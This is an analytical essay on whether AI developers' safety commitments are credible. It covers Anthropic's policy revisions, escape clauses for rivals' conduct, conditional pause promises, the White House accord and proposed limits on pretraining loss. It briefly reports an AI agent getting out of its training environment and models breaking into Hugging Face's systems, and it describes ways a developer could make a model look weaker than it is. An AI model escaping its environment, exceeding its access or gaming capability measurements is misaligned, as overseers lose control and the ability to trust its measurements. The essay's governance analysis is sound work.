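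Even the requirement for outside review may not have taken effect yet. The detailed rule applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it could argue that no current model triggers the rule. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's decision on whether a full review of that report is compulsory will be an early sign of how it interprets its declaration.

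The list for this threshold does not include a pause. Anthropic has separate commitments that depend on what its competitors do, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which every developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone. As of December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so it had not rewritten these duties since declaring that they applied.

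### How much the companies gave up

The largest sacrifice that any company demonstrably made in these cases was OpenAI's few weeks of delayed training. The time between its finding and the release was 27 days, about a seventh of a six-month pause, and OpenAI could expect to sell the model afterwards. Anthropic kept selling its models after both of its decisions. In the condition for a self-enforcing promise, C was probably small compared with what each company would have lost by visibly ignoring its own policy. Their conduct is consistent with a sincere commitment to safety, but a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

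Declaring that a threshold has been reached can also help a company. Customers can take a Critical rating as a sign that a model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, an ability OpenAI plans to sell to defenders. Investors who read that Anthropic's research is speeding up may worry about the danger, but they may also expect larger profits. Both declarations therefore brought some commercial benefit as well as a duty. A company would find it harder to announce that its best-selling model can help terrorists and that it has no adequate safeguard ready.

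The public also mainly sees the cases in which a company chooses to declare that it has crossed a threshold. If a developer reads ambiguous results in its own favor and says nothing, its record looks the same as that of a developer whose models are safe. Anthropic's August report is a rare exception, because METR could compare the private version with the public one. METR found that Anthropic was close to its threshold but had told the public only that it was below the threshold.

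## Escape clauses and the power to amend

A developer that has reached a threshold, or expects to, can also avoid the resulting duty by changing its policy. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all write their own safety frameworks and can revise them at will. A promise to pause in such a framework therefore holds only if the company doesn't change the rules first.

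A promise is only as strong as the cheapest way out of it. Let B be what a company would lose by openly breaking a promise, and A what it would lose by amending the promise and then complying with the new version. If C is again the cost of keeping the promise, the company keeps the original version only when

C ≤ the smaller of A and B

A company usually loses less by amending a promise than by breaking it. Anyone can recognize a breach when a company ignores its own policy, but a company that publishes a revision and explains it has technically broken nothing, and some of the people who relied on the old text will accept the explanation. In the earlier invented example, a firm stood to lose trust worth $45 billion by breaking its word. If it would lose only a fifth of that by amending the promise, the promise holds only while the gain from abandoning it is below $9 billion.

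### What can slow a rewrite

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

Board approval is useful when executives want to relax a rule and the directors disagree, but less so when the rule has become expensive for the whole company, because the directors, like the executives, are responsible for the company. The Trust has less reason to protect profits, but it cannot veto amendments.

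A public record makes it harder to weaken a policy unnoticed. Anthropic publishes redlines, which mark every changed word, for version 2.2 and for each revision after version 3.0. It lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers depend on the company's summary or on someone who compares the texts. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund made this comparison for GovAI and found that version 3.0 had dropped, without explanation, radiological and nuclear risks and all mention of cyber operations.

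Advance notice gives outsiders time to object while the company can still reconsider. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, but the current policy allows a change to take effect the day it is published, as version 3.0 did. OpenAI, by contrast, must give California 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to certain changes.

A delay before an amendment takes effect constrains a company even more, because the old duty still applies in the meantime. Suppose a company needs eight months to finish a safeguard, pausing costs it $1 billion a month, and amending the policy would cost it $3 billion in lost trust. If the amendment takes effect at once, it saves the company $8 billion in pause costs, so the company will amend. If the amendment takes effect after six months, it saves only $2 billion, so the company does better to pause. But a company that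 knows a year ahead that it will reach the threshold for pausing can amend the policy early and avoid the pause entirely.

Anthropic's policy also has no rule against changing a duty after the company reaches the threshold that triggers it. When the company declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, it added that it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. With the board's approval, it could change what the threshold requires and publish the new text the same day. Limiting amendments to thresholds the company has not yet reached would prevent this, but it would also stop the company from correcting a mistake.

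### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

At least five of the eight revisions in Anthropic's changelog loosened something, and most of those also added something.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Regular testing every six months instead of three; a broader exception for rivals' conduct | A threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
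| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Nothing significant |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; strictest safeguards become recommendations | Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing significant | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
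| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing significant | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: a revised threshold for novel weapons | Revised rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see full Risk Reports; narrower AI research threshold | Duty to disclose each redaction |

Some of the loosening followed a failure to comply. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late. The next version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, or less if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. That is plausible, and a three-day delay matters little, but anyone who checked only whether the company followed its current policy would have seen compliance improve partly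 because the rule had become easier to meet.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also turned one of the original triggers, early signs that a model could copy itself autonomously, into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that abilities at the level it had first set did not warrant the full safeguards. The power to amend is meant for corrections like this, since the company had chosen the original trigger before it understood the threat well.

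Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. The original exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as an imminent global catastrophe. Under the new exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger in that case.

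The exception had been for rare disasters, but it would now probably be available in an ordinary commercial race. If four rivals are close to the same threshold and each independently has an even chance of lacking equivalent safeguards, the chance that at least one lacks them is 94 percent. The exception still required Anthropic to make a public case about the danger, so using it would have been embarrassing. METR's 2023 proposal had similarly recommended that a developer using such an exception tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

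The Anthropic policy that preceded version 3.0 also did not automatically require a pause when a safeguard was missing. Anthropic promised that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could, but the company itself would have decided what was acceptable.

In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. The change had a reasonable technical basis. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. This argument didn't depend on a discovery made that month. If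 Anthropic had made the same change in October 2024, when it rewrote the whole policy, it would have looked much less like lowering the standard to meet a launch date.

The AI research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two parts in February 2026, clarified it in April and narrowed it in July. Under the July change, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to identify the start of a dramatic acceleration. Five weeks after that change, the company reported that it had not reached the threshold.

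Anthropic disclosed the new definition, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the changes to the policy. There is also a good argument for it. But when a company redefines a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is improving the measure or avoiding the result. Requiring an outside body to approve changes to a threshold once a model came near it would reduce that doubt.

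### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and divided the safeguards into two groups. Anthropic still commits to some regardless of what others do, including its existing ASL-3 protections. The rest are now recommendations for the whole industry. These include security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights. (RAND is a research institute that has published a five-level scale for protecting them.)

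Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with more modest safeguards and promises stricter ones mainly when its rivals have them or it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same behavior, but where the company once had to justify doing less, outsiders now have to persuade it to do more.

Version 3.0 also removed an AI research threshold that Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out its models had crossed. A model would have crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks after determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The replacement threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress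 into one, which had previously been the next threshold up.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security and other safety work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one simply because it cannot meet it. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the original wording and target date to a public archive, so readers can see what it once planned. This is often hard to reconstruct from a policy that has changed several times.

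### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to convince anyone else that a threshold mattered, and the US government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

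Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise if-then commitments in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He argued that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgment. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect those models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much. This put the company under pressure to argue that its models had not crossed a threshold.

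Karnofsky believed a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His main example was the biological safeguards. Many teams with other priorities had to help build reliable filters, and the policy got them to cooperate. The later security standards were so far out of reach that they gave staff little useful guidance. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He wished the first version of the policy had not suggested so strongly that the company would pause regardless of what others did.

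Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety researchers, objected that Anthropic's employees had helped create that impression. He recalled more than a dozen occasions on which they told him that the RSP bound the company "to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When he asked about an earlier, vaguer understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, employees answered that the RSP, unlike that understanding, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Habryka did not accuse Karnofsky of this, and said that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him.

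Another critic said that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and could not recall encountering such a case himself. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. His critics had also expected changes, such as better tests and safeguards, but they did not expect Anthropic to remove the commitment to pause that had led many of them to support the policy.

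Critics also quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy when it was new. Hubinger replied that they had misread him. He had been responding to a claim that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He said the text was clear on that point, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate matter. He agreed that people should now expect less from such policies, because his case for them had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become very unlikely.

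One reply to Hubinger was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would think it was a good idea when the time came. The policy did state a trigger, as Hubinger said, but his critics were right that the trigger guaranteed little. Many people who relied on the policy seem to have read its trigger closely but thought much less about the board's power to amend the policy.

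Some critics also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he stood to become extremely rich if the company kept growing. This does not refute his arguments, and he had published a case for escape clauses before he joined the company full-time. But a person who would lose a fortune in a long pause is badly placed to judge whether it is worthwhile, and most people with a say in the decision had the same conflict of interest.

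### Three ways to handle a promise one may not keep

Williams and Freund considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly, explained why, and offered something in return. They preferred the last option, although their first reaction to version 3.0 had been negative. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so in their view the company had given up less than it seemed.

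Their preference makes sense if the promise was nearly worthless, because people who wrongly expect a company to pause may put off regulation or take a job they would otherwise refuse. But the promise had probably helped to produce the biological safeguards of 2025. A commitment that Anthropic would honor if it meant a two-month delay, but not a two-year one, still has some value, and the company could have kept a limited version of its promise. Williams and Freund also suggested other duties that Anthropic could have accepted on its own, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it deployed its most capable models.

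A required delay before amendments took effect could have changed what Anthropic was obliged to do. Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold on November 10, 2026, eight and a half months after adopting version 3.0. Under the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for changes to economic rules, the old policy would still have been in force. The wording of the threshold had changed by then, so the old one might not have applied in exactly the same way. If it had, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between a long pause and openly breaking its promise. Supporters of the old policy would see this as the situation it was written for, while Karnofsky would see it as the reason to change the policy early.

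Anthropic later held back models without being required to. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean the company would press ahead whatever the risk.

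The November pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company chose this pause ex post and can end it at any time. In February, a regulator or a prospective employee could not have planned around the pause, because Anthropic had not promised it.

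### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own exception for rivals' conduct when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and find that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

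This exception is better than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024 because the public can usually see that a rival has released a system, but can't as easily know that a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also set a minimum for its safeguards, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 percent, OpenAI could reduce its own to 50 percent and still be more protective. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk might prevent so large a cut, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

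The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, leaving OpenAI to handle it through other policies. OpenAI can remove a category without any outside event, whereas an escape clause at least requires one before the company can relax a safeguard. After the removal, a model's growing ability to persuade can no longer trigger any of the framework's requirements.

In August 2026, the same month it held back its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. No new version had appeared by early December. Announcing a rewrite in advance gives outsiders a chance to comment, which they did not have when Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. But it also makes the existing framework a less reliable guide to what OpenAI will do, because nobody outside the company knows which current requirements will apply to its next models.

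Google DeepMind both strengthened and loosened its framework in February 2025. It recommended a level of security for each threshold, which made the policy much more definite than the first version of May 2024. But it also described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later, in version 3.0 of its policy. Google DeepMind's change provoked much less anger because the company had never promised as much as Anthropic and so had less to retract.

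In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities, which a policy covering only public releases would miss. These additions show that a company can amend its policy to take on new duties, although it can later remove them just as easily.

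### Counting the retreats

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI. The index's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments.

Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven independent specialists in AI and governance graded nine companies for the index, and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. Anthropic still received only a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and that xAI,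 DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

Four companies out of nine is a rough measure of retreat. It counts a company that narrowed a footnote the same as one that abandoned a promise to pause, and it ignores new duties such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. A better measure would record whether each revision tightened or loosened each clause of a framework, and how close the company was to the relevant threshold at the time. Closeness to the threshold matters most for credibility, because a company that relaxes a rule just before it would apply gives others more reason to doubt its remaining promises.

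The four companies that the evaluators criticized for weakening their commitments also appear to have ranked in the top four. A developer that promised almost nothing could receive a failing grade without weakening any commitments, because it had so few to weaken. If employees, reporters and regulators punish only broken or weakened promises, a developer can protect its reputation by promising very little. They would also have to penalize missing commitments to make a detailed framework worth the risk of having to revise it later.

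## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can also promise to hold back if its competitors do the same. This answers the usual objection to pausing alone, that everyone else would carry on. But the promise is of little use unless the developer can find out what its competitors are doing.

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause for a year so that their safeguards can catch up. The table shows what the year would be worth to A and then to B, in billions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

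| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10 and 10 | 0 and 8 |
| A continues | 8 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

Pausing together is best for both, because they keep their customers and avoid a disaster that would hurt them too. A company that pauses alone loses its customers to the other. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A does better to pause when

10q > 8q + 4(1 − q)

which means that q must be above two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer a joint pause may therefore both continue, simply because each gives the other only an even chance of pausing.

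Exchanging promises doesn't help much if neither company can check what the other is doing, since B could announce a pause and secretly keep training. Suppose instead that inspectors would expose secret training a tenth of the way through the year, and that the deceived company would then resume work. If the payoffs build up evenly over the year, the company that paused in good faith gets 3.6 instead of 0, and the company that cheated gets 4.4 instead of 8. A should then pause if it thinks B is at least 7 percent likely to keep its word.

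Inspections matter even more when there is more to gain from racing ahead. If continuing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, neither company would pause without inspections, however much it trusted the other. With inspections, about 7 percent confidence in the other would again be enough, although a company could still cheat near the end of the year, when the inspectors would catch it too late.

### Pausing "if" and pausing "unless"

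A company can promise to pause if its rival pauses, or to pause unless its rival continues. These promises require the same thing when the company knows what its rival is doing, but not when it has to guess. Suppose the company treats a condition as met only when it is at least 90 percent sure of it, and it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be pausing. It is then not sure enough that its rival is either pausing or continuing, so the "if" promise lets it continue and the "unless" promise requires it to pause.

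If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, each can wait for the other to go first, and they can race indefinitely without breaking a promise. If each promises to pause unless the other is racing, both start by pausing, and a company resumes only when it has good evidence that the other is racing. But an honest company could then pause for months while a rival that hides its work well pulls ahead.

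Anthropic's earlier safety policy made a form of "unless" promise, with an exception for careless rivals. Since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, most of its promises about competitors have been "if" promises.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made an unusually generous promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company worried that a race in the last stages of developing AGI would leave no time for safety, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

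A promise like this could make a race much safer. In Bova and colleagues' model, the leader cuts corners because the runner-up might overtake it. If the runner-up stops competing, the leader can be careful without being overtaken.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, how close that rival was to AGI, and which of them was ahead. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it has a detailed safety policy and expects AI progress to run at twice the normal rate. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI and that Anthropic will therefore not get there first, an argument the runner-up in a tight race can nearly always make.

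OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2025, and it has never announced that a rival met the condition. Even if the clause is formally still in force, there is little reason to rely on it. OpenAI would have lost little by standing down in 2018, before it had investors to repay, but much of its value now depends on continuing to compete.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix with three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that meet the policy's AI research threshold.

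| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
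| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may well be the most likely situation. In such a race, any delay would depend on what Anthropic's leaders wanted at the time.

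The second promise is hard to trigger because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is only 41 percent. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it feared that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, yet under this promise a single careless competitor still releases Anthropic from its duty to delay.

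The first promise may be closer to taking effect. It covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and future models were the basis for the company's November declaration about AI research. Anthropic could still avoid a delay by pointing to a competitor that seemed likely to catch up soon.

The third promise requires less of Anthropic but is easier to apply, because one competitor's published safeguard could trigger it. A developer that invents a cheap and effective filter can therefore put some pressure on Anthropic by describing the filter publicly. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of the three situations applies.

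Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. But in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic presents most of this as something it will not do alone, according to Mowshowitz. It also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An investor who believes this would expect slowing down alone to be very expensive.

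Anthropic plans to let in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will come from several organizations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

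As inspectors in the two-firm game, these evaluators could help OpenAI check whether Anthropic had slowed down, but Anthropic would still have to guess whether OpenAI had. Anthropic's own "if they will" promises become more useful only when its competitors allow similar scrutiny.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to independent assessments and to have an independent board-level committee review internal reports on these controls.

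The companies signed together, so none had to commit before its rivals. But the accord mainly covers controls and audits rather than how capable a model may be or when a company must pause, so a company could comply fully and still develop more capable models as fast as it liked.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In the two-firm game, one company punishes the other's cheating by resuming work. But if one signatory to the accord skips an audit, the others gain little by skipping theirs, and the public is worse off if they do. The audits also can't reassure rivals if only the audited company's directors see the results.

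Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had raised a similar concern two weeks earlier. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behavior by themselves. Among other things, companies would have to be required to fix those flaws.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing AI unanswered. A company used to outside audits could also more easily prove later that it was observing a stricter limit. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

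Critics doubted that self-policing would achieve much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. If that report is right, the weakness was in the kind of internal oversight that the accord relies on.

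No Chinese developer signed the accord, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). So even if every American rival kept to a stricter version of the accord, an American company that will slow down only if all its serious competitors do could still say its condition was unmet.

### Limits on how capable models may become

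In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit on AI capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

One argument for OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people was that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its training environment, and said this came at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or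 what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as a yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that gives each correct next word or word fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

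A limit on pretraining loss gives developers a number to agree on, an advantage over asking experts whether a model is dangerous. But developers may quickly reach a limit that looks distant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss at the old pace, but about four months at the new one.

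In his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

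OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them as equally capable. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

A company could also make a capable model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on that text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the company's training code and data, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company has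 an ordinary technical reason to change how its models split text into pieces.

A limit may become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies couldn't fully use, and a company that broke the limit could use them all at once. In the two-firm game, this would raise the payoff from continuing alone. If it rose from 8 to 12, for example, neither company would keep pausing without inspections. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay provides more time and developers can improve a poor standard later.

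Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. This would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it would give companies a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore propose a broad definition. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

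### When coordination may be illegal

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break American competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. A company may decide by itself to slow down, even if it expects its rivals to do the same, but agreeing with them to slow down creates legal risk.

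On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public support for an idea seems weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of anything more definite.

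Promises of the form "we will if they will" are more definite. If two companies each publish one and then both pause, a court could see an offer and an acceptance. To make the pause credible, the companies would need a precise limit, a way to detect cheating and a response to it. A price-fixing cartel needs the same things, so adding them could make the pause look more like an illegal agreement.

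The companies could argue that the pause protected the public, and courts often accept industry safety standards. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The White House accord carries less antitrust risk than a shared limit, because audits and internal controls don't directly restrict what a company can sell.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share test methods without much legal risk, but a joint promise to stop training is a much clearer restraint on competition. A broad waiver could let the largest developers divide up the market or shut out smaller ones in the name of safety.

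In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which agreements the government was unlikely to challenge, but customers could still sue, as the subscribers did in September. A law that set the same limit for every developer would largely avoid the problem, and competitors are generally free to lobby together for one.

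## Enforcement by reputation: lessons from sovereign debt

Without a law of that kind, most promises by AI developers depend on reputation. The longest record of how well reputation works comes from lending to governments, most of which repay most of the time even though creditors can do little to force them. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, by Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, notes that the assets creditors could seize abroad are trivial next to what most poorer countries owe. A lender can sue in the borrower's courts, which may refuse to hear the case, or in its own country, where judges often treat foreign states as immune. Even before 1929, creditors' governments rarely sent troops to collect.

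### Why a state repays

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explained this mainly by the threat of losing access to credit. Suppose a country's income alternates between 80 in a bad year and 120 in a good one. (These figures are invented.) It borrows 20 each bad year at 10 percent interest and repays 22 each good year. If it ever keeps the 22, nobody lends to it again. It would then gain in every good year and lose in every bad one, so it repays as long as

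gain from keeping 22 in a good year ≤ δ × loss from going without 20 in the next bad year

Here δ is the discount factor, as in the condition for a self-enforcing promise. Both sides measure well-being instead of money, because an extra dollar matters more in a bad year. If a given percentage change in spending matters equally at every level of spending, and the country discounts the future at the same 10 percent, the largest loan it would repay is about 20. If its income moved only between 90 and 110, the limit would be about 1. A country with a steady income would lose little if it lost access to credit, so lenders can't safely lend it much.

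Eaton and Gersovitz also identified borrowers on whom the threat doesn't work. A country that plans to borrow for some years and then never again will stop paying as soon as its repayments exceed its new loans. A fast-growing country may do the same, because it doesn't expect to need credit once it is rich. Charging a defaulter a higher interest rate on its next loan doesn't deter default either, since it can default on that loan too.

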